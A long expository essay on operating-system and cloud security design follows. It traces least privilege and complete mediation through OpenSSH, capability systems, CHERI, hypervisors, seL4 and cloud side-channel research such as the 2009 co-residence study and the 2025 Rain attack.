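The division of labour in OpenSSH has hardly changed since 2002. An unprivileged process reads data from clients that have not yet logged in, while a monitor process running as root answers a limited set of requests. After login, a process with the user's own rights takes over the connection. The mechanisms have changed more. One program became several, and in October 2026 the developers gave up sandboxing on new versions of macOS because the interface they depended on had disappeared. The split still relies on separate processes and user IDs, which are as old as Unix, and the monitor still needs root.

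The October release, version 10.6, also provides an unusually direct test of least privilege. As OpenSSH (2026) explains, a few old systems, such as QNX 6, can't pass file descriptors between processes and let only root create terminals. On those systems, the process that served a logged-in user had to keep root privileges. Two reporters separately found that users could exploit this to bypass controls, for example by accepting connections on network ports normally reserved for root. On other systems, the corresponding process had only the user's own rights, so the kernel blocked such requests. The developers disabled the affected features on the old systems and plan to stop supporting those systems unless someone finds a way to do without root.

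## Capabilities and access control lists: two rival ways to grant authority

Unix grants authority in two ways. The nine permission bits on a file are a very short access control list, while the file descriptor that OpenSSH's monitor passes to another process works much like a capability. Computer scientists have argued for decades about which approach to use. The 1975 principles don't require either, but the choice affects how easily a designer can follow least privilege.

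### One table, two ways to store it

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access rights as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small example, shown here with plainer file names:

| | Password file | Mark's file | Message of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
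| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

In a real system most cells would be empty, so Lampson thought it impractical to store the whole table. A system can instead store each column with its file. The column for Mark's file is then an access control list, which lists Alice and Carol as users who may write to it. Or the system can store each row with its user. Bob then holds two capabilities, one for reading the password file and one for reading the message of the day. Bob can't access Mark's file under either arrangement, because both record the same policy.

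The differences appear when somebody wants to change who has access or find out who has it. Suppose Mark wants to revoke Carol's access to his file. He can delete her entry from an access control list, but if she holds a capability, she may have stored it where he can't find it and given copies to other people. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that in a simple capability system, Mark's only remedy is to destroy the original file, which would also cut off Alice.

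Lists also make it easier to find out who can reach a file. Mark can read the names on the file's list, although anyone allowed to edit the list could add more. In a capability system, he would have to search the whole machine for copies of the capability, and then for every way someone could get to a copy.

Capabilities work better than lists when a user runs a program that needs only some of the user's authority. If Bob runs a program to print the message of the day, a list system normally treats the program as Bob, so the program can also read the password file. With capabilities, Bob can give the program the right to read the message and nothing else. A list could in principle name a single running program, and Lampson's matrix allows for this. But programs start and stop all the time, and Miller and colleagues knew of no list system that tried to update its lists to match.

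Saltzer and Schroeder suggested combining capabilities and access control lists. People would grant and withdraw permission through lists, and the system would turn the lists into capabilities at its lowest layer, where checks have to be fast. Multics worked roughly like this, with descriptors serving as capabilities.

### The confused deputy

A helper program can do damage even if all its authority was granted intentionally. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX and wanted it to record statistics in a file there called STAT, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

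Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose the name BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested write access to that file. The operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked the request and applied its rules correctly, so complete mediation did not fail. The problem arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

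The obvious repairs did not work. If the compiler refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would block customers who had a right to write there. If it blocked only BILL, someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

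Least privilege would have saved the billing records, because the compiler only needed to write to STAT. But a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging output file and destroyed the statistics.

In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the customer supplies a capability for the output file instead of its name. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. A customer who has no capability for BILL cannot supply one. The old Unix mail command was also a confused deputy, with root's authority in place of the compiler's licence.

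Capabilities don't rule out confusion altogether. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can still go wrong if it tries every capability it holds until one works. Neumann (2017), in *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles*, turns this lesson into a principle that the eight from 1975 did not include. Called "intentional use", it requires a program with several rights to specify which one it is exercising. Hardy's compiler is a good argument for adding this rule.

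### Could capabilities be withdrawn or contained?

By the 1980s, researchers were publishing arguments that capabilities had faults no designer could cure. Miller and colleagues reply to three common claims.

Access control lists and capabilities can store the same access matrix, so some people consider them equivalent. But the matrix is a snapshot that doesn't specify who may change its cells or how a program refers to a file when it makes a request. Hardy's compiler went wrong because of how it referred to a file.

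Another objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them. This is literally true, but an owner can work around it. If Mark owns a file, he can give Carol a capability for a small forwarding program instead of the file. The forwarder relays her requests until Mark tells it to stop, which makes her capability and every copy she has handed out useless. Redell described this scheme in 1974, and Saltzer and Schroeder discussed it the following year. They noted that it did little to show an owner who had access. Mark also has to set up the forwarder before he shares the file, whereas he can remove a name from an access control list without preparing in advance.

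The remaining claim is that capability systems can't confine information. Boebert argued this in 1984 with a military example. Suppose Alice works at a lower security level than Bob. Bob may read a file at Alice's level but must not write to it, because he could leak secrets that way. Alice, who may write to the file, stores her write capability in it. Bob reads the capability and can now use it to write secrets to the file.

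Miller and colleagues answer that the attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems control the two separately, so they can let Bob read data from the lower level without letting him pick up capabilities there. A formal proof published in 2000 confirmed that such systems can enforce the rule. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace such mistakes to analyses that considered only who held which rights, and not what a program like the forwarder does with its rights.

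In a mailing-list post named after the paper, *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) complained that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice. His complaint seems unfair about confinement, which working systems had achieved, but it is a better objection to the comparison as a whole. Miller and colleagues compare mostly experimental capability systems with the list systems that ordinary customers used, and they acknowledge that some of the lists' weaknesses come from common practice rather than from lists themselves. Their replies also don't give Mark an easy way to find out who can reach his file.

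### CAP, Hydra, KeyKOS and EROS

Much of the evidence on how early capability systems performed comes from Levy's 1984 history, *Capability-Based Computer Systems*. Its chapter *The Cambridge CAP Computer* covers a machine that Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes began designing in 1970 and that was running by 1976. A CAP capability specified the start and size of a stretch of memory and the kinds of access permitted. A program could derive a narrower capability from it, such as read-only access to part of the stretch, but never a broader one.

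This made CAP slower and less flexible. An ordinary program needed four extra memory references to reach a single word, though special hardware cached recent results and avoided most of them. Each capability also referred to a table that belonged to one process, so it was hard to pass to another, and CAP lost some of the advantage that capabilities have in delegating authority. Levy still considered CAP the first successful capability hardware and software system built by a university.

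Hydra, at Carnegie-Mellon University, ran on as many as sixteen minicomputers that had no hardware support for capabilities, so software had to implement them. According to Levy's chapter *The Hydra System*, switching from one set of capabilities to another took more than 35 milliseconds. Hydra's designers had wanted programmers to apply least privilege by dividing programs into many small parts, each with few rights, but the delay gave programmers a reason to write large parts with many rights. The system never became popular with the university's programmers, and the hardware was scrapped in March 1980.

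Accounts differ on whether Hydra could revoke access. Levy says in *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures* that IBM's System/38 was the only machine in the book that had attempted revocation. But *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, by Cohen and Jefferson, describes Hydra's mechanisms for both revocation and confinement.

Hardy's company, Key Logic, built KeyKOS entirely on capabilities. Hardy had feared that they would take up most of the storage, but the company's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable list systems because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. He also called the performance excellent, though he was describing his own product. KeyKOS could create confined programs. Karger, who had helped break into Multics, believed that capability systems had a fundamental problem with confinement, but he accepted that KeyKOS's method worked. Shapiro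 and colleagues later built EROS along similar lines, and seL4 is a more recent capability-based kernel.

### Why lists won

Miller and colleagues think the myths scared people away from capabilities, but the dates suggest that this was at most part of the reason. Boebert published his argument four years after Carnegie-Mellon dismantled Hydra's hardware, and by then Unix was already spreading with its permission bits.

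Overhead is a better explanation for the early years. Unix recorded a file's permissions in nine bits, whereas a single System/38 capability took 16 bytes. Capability systems also had to search for unreachable objects, because most of these systems had no owner to delete an object and no simple way to tell when deletion was safe. However, Levy saw no inherent reason for capability systems to be slower than conventional ones, and blamed particular designs and unsuitable hardware.

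Lists also suit administrators, who think in terms of people. A manager who has to show an auditor which employees can see the payroll can print the list. This gives lists an advantage in psychological acceptability, and capabilities have no good equivalent.

Capabilities were also hard to adopt gradually. Most software expects to open a file by name, with all the authority of whoever is running it. Hardy insisted that a system had to be built on capabilities from the start, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms had the disadvantages of both. If he was right, a vendor had to replace nearly everything at once, and each year of new software written for Unix or Windows made that more expensive.

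### Capabilities inside Unix and on the web

The more successful attempts have built on what people already had, against Hardy's advice. File descriptors were an obvious place to start, but Miller and colleagues point out that ordinary file permissions still control the channel through which one process sends a descriptor to another.

In 2010, Robert Watson and colleagues at Cambridge and Google presented Capsicum, an extension to Unix that is now part of FreeBSD. A program opens the files it needs and then makes a system call to enter "capability mode". From then on, it can't leave that mode or open anything by its global name. It can use only the descriptors it already has or that other processes send it. Capsicum can also limit each descriptor, for instance to reading. Programmers can convert one program at a time while the rest of the system keeps using access control lists.

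The access tokens that websites issue work similarly. An application with a token for someone's calendar can read it without knowing the person's password. But most tokens are plain strings of characters, so anyone who copies one can use it, and a system can't easily tell a token from other data. Boebert's objection therefore applies to these tokens, although it fails against KeyKOS. Websites reduce the danger by making many tokens expire quickly.

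Habitat Chronicles (2017) reports that capabilities have also been used in programming languages, smart contracts and distributed file storage. In most of these cases, the designers were building something new and had no existing permission lists to replace.

### CHERI: capabilities in the processor

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) puts capabilities back in hardware, where CAP had them. It came out of a joint project by Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) announced the project and noted that capabilities had seen little general-purpose use.

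In an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number that gives an address in memory, and a program can treat any number as a pointer. A CHERI pointer is a capability. It contains an address, bounds that set the lowest and highest addresses the program may reach with it, and permissions, such as reading, writing or executing. A separate bit, the validity tag, marks it as genuine. The processor checks the tag, bounds and permissions whenever the program uses the pointer.

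Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes for a user's name and an attacker sends 120. On an ordinary processor, a C program that doesn't check the length writes the extra 20 bytes into adjacent memory, which is called a buffer overflow. On CHERI, the pointer's bounds end at the hundredth byte, so the processor stops the program when it tries to write the next one. An attacker who overwrites a pointer with ordinary data gains little, because the write clears the pointer's validity tag and the processor will no longer accept it. A program can narrow a capability's bounds or permissions but can't widen them.

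Saltzer and Schroeder described almost the same tag in 1975. Each word of memory would have an extra bit to show whether it held a capability, and any ordinary write would turn the bit off. The System/38 also used tags. The mechanism, and not just the principle, has returned after decades of limited use.

Neumann, who worked on CHERI, finds that it supports most of the 1975 principles. Programs can't forge capabilities or avoid the checks, which gives complete mediation of memory. A programmer can also give each part of a program only the pointers it needs. CHERI does not deal with covert channels, the leaks that arise when programs share resources, so least common mechanism still depends on how engineers build each chip. Older programs can run alongside those converted to use CHERI.

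The best-known estimate of CHERI's benefits comes from Microsoft, whose security staff judged in 2020 that it, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. The estimate is based on past bug reports, not on a count of failed attacks. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group, claims more broadly in *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology* that the technology is designed to counter "up to 70% of common cyberattacks". That figure is more doubtful, because many common attacks rely on stolen passwords or on deceiving people and need no memory flaw.

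One drawback of CHERI capabilities is that every pointer takes up twice as much memory. Kurd (2025), in *CHERI-RISC-V Standardisation*, gives the size of a capability as 128 bits on a 64-bit machine and 64 bits on a 32-bit one. The effect on speed varies with the program and the chip. The CHERI Alliance, whose members sell the technology, promises the same performance and power consumption as before.

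CHERI was only beginning to reach the market in 2026. Codasip, a European processor designer, announced the first commercial version for RISC-V, an open processor standard, in October 2023, according to RISC-V International's *Codasip announces first commercial implementation of CHERI memory protection* (2023). In April 2026, Codasip (2026) said it was selling its low-end processor business to concentrate on secure chips. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) presented the first chip to implement CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small embedded devices. A co-founder of the chip's maker, SCI Semiconductor, wrote the post. CHERIoT (2025) had said the chip would scale up to mass production in 2026. The British government has set aside £21 million for the technology, of which almost £15 million is going to SCI Semiconductor and two other organisations.

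The common standard is behind schedule. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled final approval for August 2025. Programmers were still working from a draft in May 2026, when they added the first basic support to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, according to LLVM's *[RISC-V][MC] Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026). RISC-V International's draft classes support for hypervisors, the programs that run several virtual machines on one computer, as experimental. Cloud servers depend on hypervisors, so small devices are likely to get CHERI first.

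## Kernels and hypervisors: complete mediation by trusted code that keeps growing

Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor are in tension. The monitor has to check every access, so each new kind of device, file or network connection gives it more work, but it also has to stay small enough to analyse completely. The 54,000-line Multics supervisor was already too big for that, and most kernels since have been far bigger.

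Even code that improves access checking makes the trusted code larger. In their 2002 commentary, Karger and Schell compared Multics with SELinux, the US National Security Agency's set of stricter access controls for Linux. The entire Multics ring 0 supervisor of 1973 took up about 628 kilobytes. The SELinux module and its example policy took up an estimated 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself. Karger and Schell called these numbers very inexact, but even with a large error, the SELinux module and policy would still be bigger than the Multics supervisor.

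One way out is to leave the large operating system alone and put a smaller monitor underneath it. A hypervisor can do this.

### How a hypervisor mediates

A hypervisor runs each operating system, called a guest, in its own virtual machine. The guest is designed to control the hardware, so the hypervisor has to let it run normally without giving it real control.

Hypervisors usually run the guest with reduced privileges. If the guest tries to change which interrupts the processor will accept, the processor stops the guest and starts the hypervisor, because only fully privileged code may make that change. This is called a trap. The hypervisor changes the setting in its record of that virtual machine and lets the guest continue. Additions, comparisons and other harmless instructions run directly on the processor, which saves a lot of time.

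A hypervisor that relies on traps achieves complete mediation only if every sensitive instruction traps, meaning every instruction that reveals or changes the processor's privileged state. Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out this requirement in 1974. Saltzer and Schroeder cited Popek for the principle of least common mechanism.

Memory needs a different method, because programs refer to it too often for each reference to trap. An operating system keeps page tables, which translate the addresses in a program into locations in physical memory. A guest that could enter any location in these tables could read another guest's data. The hypervisor therefore keeps its own version, called shadow page tables, in which it replaces the guest's locations with ones in the memory assigned to that guest. The processor checks every reference against the shadow tables. Multics divided the work in much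 the same way, with the supervisor filling in descriptors and the hardware enforcing them. Many newer processors translate the guest's locations into the assigned ones themselves.

Devices are more awkward because a guest operates a disk drive by reading and writing its control registers, and something has to respond as the drive would. If the hypervisor imitates a real drive in software, existing operating systems work unchanged, but the hypervisor needs code for every device it imitates. Alternatively, its designers can invent a simpler device and write a new driver for each guest operating system.

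### A secure hypervisor for the VAX

Digital Equipment Corporation chose the simpler device, a hypervisor, for its VAX computers in the 1980s. Paul Karger, one of the two officers who had broken into Multics, thought of the project with Steve Lipner after a 1981 security conference. Karger, Zurko and colleagues wrote in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the aim was a commercial-quality system that could earn an A1 rating, the US government's highest. Multics had reached B2, two classes lower.

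Digital had first considered a small secure kernel with a program on top that imitated VMS, its main operating system. That program would have cost about as much to develop as VMS and would have needed updating whenever VMS changed. A hypervisor only had to reproduce the processor's interface, which was simpler than that of VMS and changed less often, so VMS and ULTRIX, Digital's version of Unix, could run on it with few modifications.

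The design drew directly on work from the 1970s. Researchers had proposed hypervisors as a security measure in 1973, and another company had spent six years fitting a security kernel to IBM's hypervisor. Digital's team took its layered structure largely from the Multics kernel research. Code in one layer could call the layers below it but never those above, so a reviewer had fewer interactions to consider.

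The VAX did not meet Popek and Goldberg's requirement, since several sensitive instructions ran without trapping. Digital changed the processor's microcode, the internal program that carries out each instruction, so that these instructions trapped inside a virtual machine. VMS also used all four of the VAX's rings, which left none for the hypervisor. The team put the guest's two innermost rings into a single real ring and kept the most privileged ring for the hypervisor. This removed the barrier between VMS's two innermost rings, but VMS already let any program in the outer of the two enter the inner one at will.

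Karger and colleagues also left things out to keep the kernel simple. Each virtual machine got a fixed amount of memory, so the kernel needed no code for moving pages to disk. It controlled access to whole virtual disks rather than to the individual files on them. Even so, it had 48,785 executable statements, all running with full privilege. Its layers were a convention that programmers followed, with no hardware barriers between them.

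An A1 rating required a mathematical proof about the design. The team was writing a formal specification of the kernel, expected to run to about 12,400 lines, and using a theorem prover to show that the specification obeyed the security policy. Only an informal argument connected the specification to the code. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that flaws could survive in the code, though writing the specification had already exposed several. Colleagues reviewed each developer's changes, however small, and the development machine stood in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. Digital also planned to send customers the tamper-checking program separately from the software it checked, so that one compromised delivery could not affect both. Karger and Schell had already demonstrated the risk with a trap door that reached the Pentagon in an ordinary software delivery.

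About 40 engineers and managers used the system for their daily work. Depending on the task, it gave them 30% to 90% of the capacity of ordinary VMS. Outside customers began testing it in late 1989, with good results.

Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner (2015), the manager who made the decision, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the market was insufficient. The computers it ran on had become slow and expensive compared with newer models, and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. US export rules threatened sales even to close allies. To save time, the team had also left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network. This kept the code smaller, as economy of mechanism recommends, but prospective customers complained.

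The cancellation is evidence about demand rather than security, since hostile users never got to attack the finished product. Lipner also reports that by the late 1990s, products with government security ratings withstood attack no better than unrated ones. However, nearly all the rated products had low ratings, which required security features but neither a proof nor a small core. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above.

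### A floppy drive in the cloud

Commercial hypervisors more often imitated real devices. Two widely used hypervisors, KVM and Xen, relied on code from QEMU, a program that does this. In 2015 Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found a flaw in QEMU's imitation of a floppy disk controller. A malicious program inside a virtual machine could overflow a buffer by sending the controller certain commands, then run its own instructions on the host computer. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* describes how he worked with vendors so that patches were ready when he announced the flaw on 13 May.

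The faulty floppy-drive code had been in QEMU since 2004, according to Infosec Institute's *VENOM Vulnerability Opens Millions of Virtual Machines to Attack*, though hardly anyone used floppy disks by 2015. eWeek's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk* lists VMware's and Microsoft's hypervisors as unaffected, so imitating old hardware did not make this particular flaw inevitable. The "millions" in Infosec Institute's headline refers to machines that might have been vulnerable, not break-ins.

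The flaw in VENOM was in the emulator code that handled the guest's commands to the floppy controller. Complete mediation still worked, because the commands went to the emulator as they should have. A hypervisor that offers more devices has more such code, and an attacker can choose the device whose code programmers have examined least. Digital's hypervisor could also have had flaws in its device code, but there was much less of it to search.

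### From ten thousand lines to forty million

KVM is part of the Linux kernel, so a host that uses it also depends on Linux. Linux had about 10,000 lines of code when it was first released in 1991 and about 176,000 at version 1.0 in 1994. Biggs, Lee and Heiser put the kernel at 26 million lines in *The Jury Is In* (2018). By early 2025 the source had passed 40 million, counting comments and blank lines.

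Biggs and colleagues calculated that Linux had about 13,000 faults in 2018, assuming an optimistic rate of one fault in every 2,000 lines. This overstates the danger to any one computer, because much of the source is drivers for hardware that the computer doesn't have. Their figure of 60 to 65 million lines for the Windows kernel is even less reliable. It comes from an answer on a public question site to a question about the size of Windows 10, which includes far more than its kernel.

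Linux and Windows have monolithic kernels, in which the file system, the network code and most device drivers run with full privilege. An error in any of them can expose the whole system. A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions, such as managing memory and passing messages. The other services run as separate, ordinary processes, much as OpenSSH separates its login code from its monitor. Each process has only the permissions it needs, so a touchscreen driver can reach little besides the touchscreen.

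The L4 family of microkernels grew from about 6,000 lines to 9,000 in twenty years. Its 9,000-line member, seL4, controls access with capabilities.

### What the seL4 proof covers

In 2009 seL4's developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as a formal specification requires. Digital's team had attempted a proof only about its system's design. The US government had considered a class above A1 for systems with verified code, but deferred it when it issued the final criteria in 1983.

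The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled kernel on some processors, so it no longer depended on the compiler. The developers also proved that the kernel can prevent one program from reading or altering another's data, although the proof about reading does not cover leaks through timing. Drivers and file systems run outside the kernel, and none of these proofs shows that they are correct.

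The blog post *microkernels really do improve security* (2018) puts the original verification of seL4 at about 12 person-years, with many more since. Building and verifying seL4 cost two to three times as much as developing a similar system by ordinary methods. The post also states that the effort grows with the square of the code's size, and concludes that verifying Linux is infeasible. Taken literally, that rule gives about 100 million person-years for the Linux of 2018. The rule comes from proofs that took much skilled labour, so less laborious methods could change the conclusion, but they would still need a precise specification of what millions of lines of Linux are supposed to do.

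### How many Linux flaws would a small kernel have contained?

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of a small kernel. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated critical as of late 2017, and asked what each would have done in a hypothetical system with all of Linux's functions, built on seL4. They considered the effect on a hypothetical bug-free application that needed the network, file storage and a display. Two of the researchers classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify.

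| Effect on the application with a small kernel | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, provided the kernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| A service it uses can fail, but its data is safe | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker can still read or alter some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| Same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless accessories. On Linux, an attacker could send the driver a malformed packet and possibly run instructions with the kernel's full privileges. If the driver had run as a separate process, it could have communicated with little beyond the Wi-Fi service and the applications that used it. One of the five flaws that a small kernel would not have mitigated was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared connection inside the phone, which an attacker could use to replace the software that starts the phone and runs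 before any kernel.

The researchers' main result is that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical. That figure includes the largest group in the table, flaws that would still have given the attacker access to some of the application's data. The firmer figure is the 40% of flaws that would have had no effect at all, though for a quarter of these, that result depends on the proof as well as on the kernel's size.

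Heiser helped to develop seL4, and the classifiers knew which result would favour it. The imaginary application also protects itself in ways that Biggs and colleagues accept most existing programs don't, such as encrypting what it sends. The study doesn't count the new flaws that programmers would introduce while rebuilding Linux's functions. The sample is also lopsided, since 74 of the 115 flaws have catalogue numbers from 2016 or 2017. Still, the study compares two structures using the same list of flaws, and readers can check each classification. It therefore supports least privilege and a small trusted core more specifically than a general observation that big systems fail.

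### The CrowdStrike outage

Kernel code can do great harm even without an attacker. CrowdStrike, where Geffner had found VENOM, sells a security product, Falcon, that runs partly in the Windows kernel. There it can observe programs and files from the moment the computer starts, and malware has difficulty switching it off. These are two of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. But Falcon also adds privileged code, which makes the remaining condition, smallness, harder to meet.

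On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update file for its Falcon software. The file called for a twenty-first input value, but the software supplied only twenty, so Falcon read past the end of a list in memory. Because this happened in the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer, whereas Windows would have stopped an ordinary program that made the same error. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and someone had to repair them by hand.

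Microsoft responded by working with security companies on ways to run their products outside the kernel. In June 2025 it announced that a private preview of the necessary Windows features would begin the following month. This gave the companies an alternative to kernel drivers but did not prohibit them. A product outside the kernel still needs enough information to detect an attack and protection against being disabled, so Windows must provide both through a new interface. Microsoft has to get that additional code right, but each security company would no longer need its own privileged version.

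### The case for a large kernel

For a long time, speed was the main argument for monolithic kernels. A Linux program that reads a file enters and leaves the kernel once. With a microkernel, the request goes through the kernel to a separate file service, and the answer comes back the same way, which doubles the kernel crossings and adds two switches between processes. Microkernels in the 1980s were slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on an operating system based on one.

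L4 weakened this argument in 1993 by making messages between processes much faster. A round trip typically takes 500 to 800 processor cycles, which Biggs and colleagues put at a fraction of a microsecond on modern hardware. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, estimated the overhead for a busy system that makes 61,000 requests to the kernel each second. If each request needs two extra round trips of 1,000 cycles, the extra trips use 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one 3-gigahertz processor core. This counts only the switching, and a badly divided system could need many more round trips. Heiser's practical test, LionsOS, is for embedded devices, which need far fewer functions than a desktop computer or a cloud server.

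Compatibility is a stronger argument now. Developers have put tens of billions of dollars' worth of work into Linux, by the blog post's estimate, and much of it supports particular hardware or behaviour that existing programs rely on. A replacement has to reproduce that work before most customers can use it. Microkernels have done better where customers could start from scratch or needed less of that work. QNX, for example, runs in many safety-critical systems.

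Large kernels also sell because of their features. Smith observes that Saltzer and Kaashoek recommend "sweeping simplifications" in their 2009 textbook, whereas the 1975 tutorial called for simplicity throughout. He sees the change as a response to the growing complexity of systems. Putting a small hypervisor under a large operating system is one such simplification. It keeps the old software and its features, and it can keep a break-in at one guest from spreading to the others. It does not protect the data inside that guest, where every program still depends on the whole of Linux or Windows.

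## Public clouds: shared machines and excess permissions

Even if a hypervisor checks every request from its virtual machines, information can still leak between them because they share hardware. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described virtual machines as completely unaware of one another, "except that each runs more slowly than usual". A program can measure its own delays, which reveal something about the other virtual machines. The principle of least common mechanism is a warning about such leaks.

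Cheap personal computers made that warning less urgent, because people who distrusted one another no longer had to share a machine. By the time Smith described this change in 2012, clouds were already reversing it. Amazon had been renting out virtual machines since 2006, and providers earn more from a server when several customers share it. These customers, called tenants, don't know who else is using their server, and almost anyone with a credit card can become a tenant.

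Tenants on the same server share its hypervisor, memory chips, disks and network connection, and often some of its processor caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Beyond the server, they share the provider's control services, which create virtual machines, store passwords and keys, and manage databases for thousands of customers.

### Renting a place beside the target

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) tested whether an ordinary customer of Amazon's cloud could get a virtual machine onto the same server as a chosen target. Amazon assigned internal network addresses in regular blocks, so a target's address revealed its zone and the size of its virtual machine. The researchers rented virtual machines of the same size in the same zone to use as probes. They launched 20 within about five minutes of the target's launch, because Amazon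 tended to put machines that started at about the same time on the same server. A probe could tell when it shared the target's server because all the virtual machines on a server sent their network traffic through one privileged virtual machine, whose address was visible.

The method succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts against targets that the researchers had rented themselves. A small virtual machine cost 10 cents an hour, so 20 probes cost $2 an hour. In another experiment, the method worked about as often two days after the targets had started. The researchers also tried an undirected search. Its 1,785 probes over 18 days shared physical machines with 141 of 1,686 public web servers, or 8.4%.

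Once beside a target, a probe could fill a cache with its own data, let the neighbour run, and time how long it took to read the data again. A slow read meant the neighbour had pushed some of that data out of the cache. Such indirect leaks are called side channels. On Amazon's servers, Ristenpart and colleagues used this side channel to estimate how much traffic a neighbouring website was receiving. On a similar machine in their laboratory, they detected when someone was typing and missed only 5% of keystrokes, whose timing can help an attacker guess a password. They did not extract cryptographic keys, which they expected to be harder on a busy cloud.

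### Stealing a key from another tenant

*Rain*, which Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues disclosed in August 2025, describes an attack that took a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. The attack combined two weaknesses related to Spectre, a family of flaws in how processors run instructions early based on guesses.

One of these weaknesses, known since January 2018, lets a guest read whatever is in the fastest cache of its processor core. Clouds with older chips had been clearing that cache at risky moments and never running two customers on one core at the same time, but the hypervisor still shared cores with its guests. The other weakness was a common pattern in the hypervisor's code that seemed harmless by itself. An attacker could use it to make the hypervisor load another customer's data into the cache, where the first weakness exposed it.

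The attack recovered the whole key in 25 of 28 runs, after about 14 hours on average. It also worked in all ten runs on a server that Hertogh and colleagues had kept busy. Neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected the experiments, which lasted several months. For safety, the researchers rented whole servers and attacked only their own virtual machines, so they did not have to find a stranger's machine first. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers used the same hardware and software as the ones rented whole.

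On Amazon's cloud, the same technique exposed some of the hypervisor's own data but nothing from other tenants. Amazon's hypervisor did not keep access to its guests' memory, so an attacker could not make it load that memory. This is least privilege applied to the hypervisor. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its customers' data was not at risk. The experiments support this, although the researchers did not check every place where copies of the data might remain. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given, and added a similar separation to its vulnerable servers.

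An attacker can still get a program onto the same server as a target. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) presents a general strategy for doing this in "serverless" clouds, where the provider decides which server runs each short program. It also proposes a low-overhead way of assigning programs to servers that partly isolates customers from one another.

Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its own network, had two such problems in 2026. The Hacker News reported in *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) that researchers read a login token from a neighbouring program at up to 12 bits a second. At that speed, a 300-character token would take a little over three minutes to read. Cloudflare said it had mitigated the attack. The second problem was a flaw in Cloudflare's Containers service that could expose data earlier programs had left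 on a disk (Cloudflare, 2026), even if the two customers were never on the server at the same time.

### The price of sharing less

Ristenpart and colleagues thought that hiding the network's layout would only slow attackers down, and that nobody could be sure they had found every side channel. They recommended letting customers pay for a server that no other customer uses. Amazon now offers this, but it suits large customers better than small ones. A server in the 2009 study appeared to hold eight small virtual machines, so a customer who needed one would have had to pay for eight.

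Dedicated cores are a cheaper compromise. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that most of its virtual machines keep their cores for as long as they run and share them with no other customer. This rules out the 2009 keystroke attack, which worked only when attacker and target took turns on one core. But a dedicated core does nothing while its customer is idle, so Amazon also sells cheaper "burstable" machines, which can take turns on a core. The hypervisor clears what the previous customer left there. Even machines with dedicated cores may share the processor's larger, slower cache with other customers, depending on their size.

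Dedicated cores also don't separate a tenant from the hypervisor, which is why the 2025 attack still worked on part of Amazon's system. Amazon has reduced what the hypervisor does by moving network and disk functions to separate hardware. In 2009, a privileged virtual machine did much of this work on the same processor as the tenants. Customers' network and disk data now stays out of the main processor's caches while Amazon's code handles it. This design requires custom hardware, which a small provider would struggle to develop. The hardware must also be trustworthy, because it still serves every tenant on the server.

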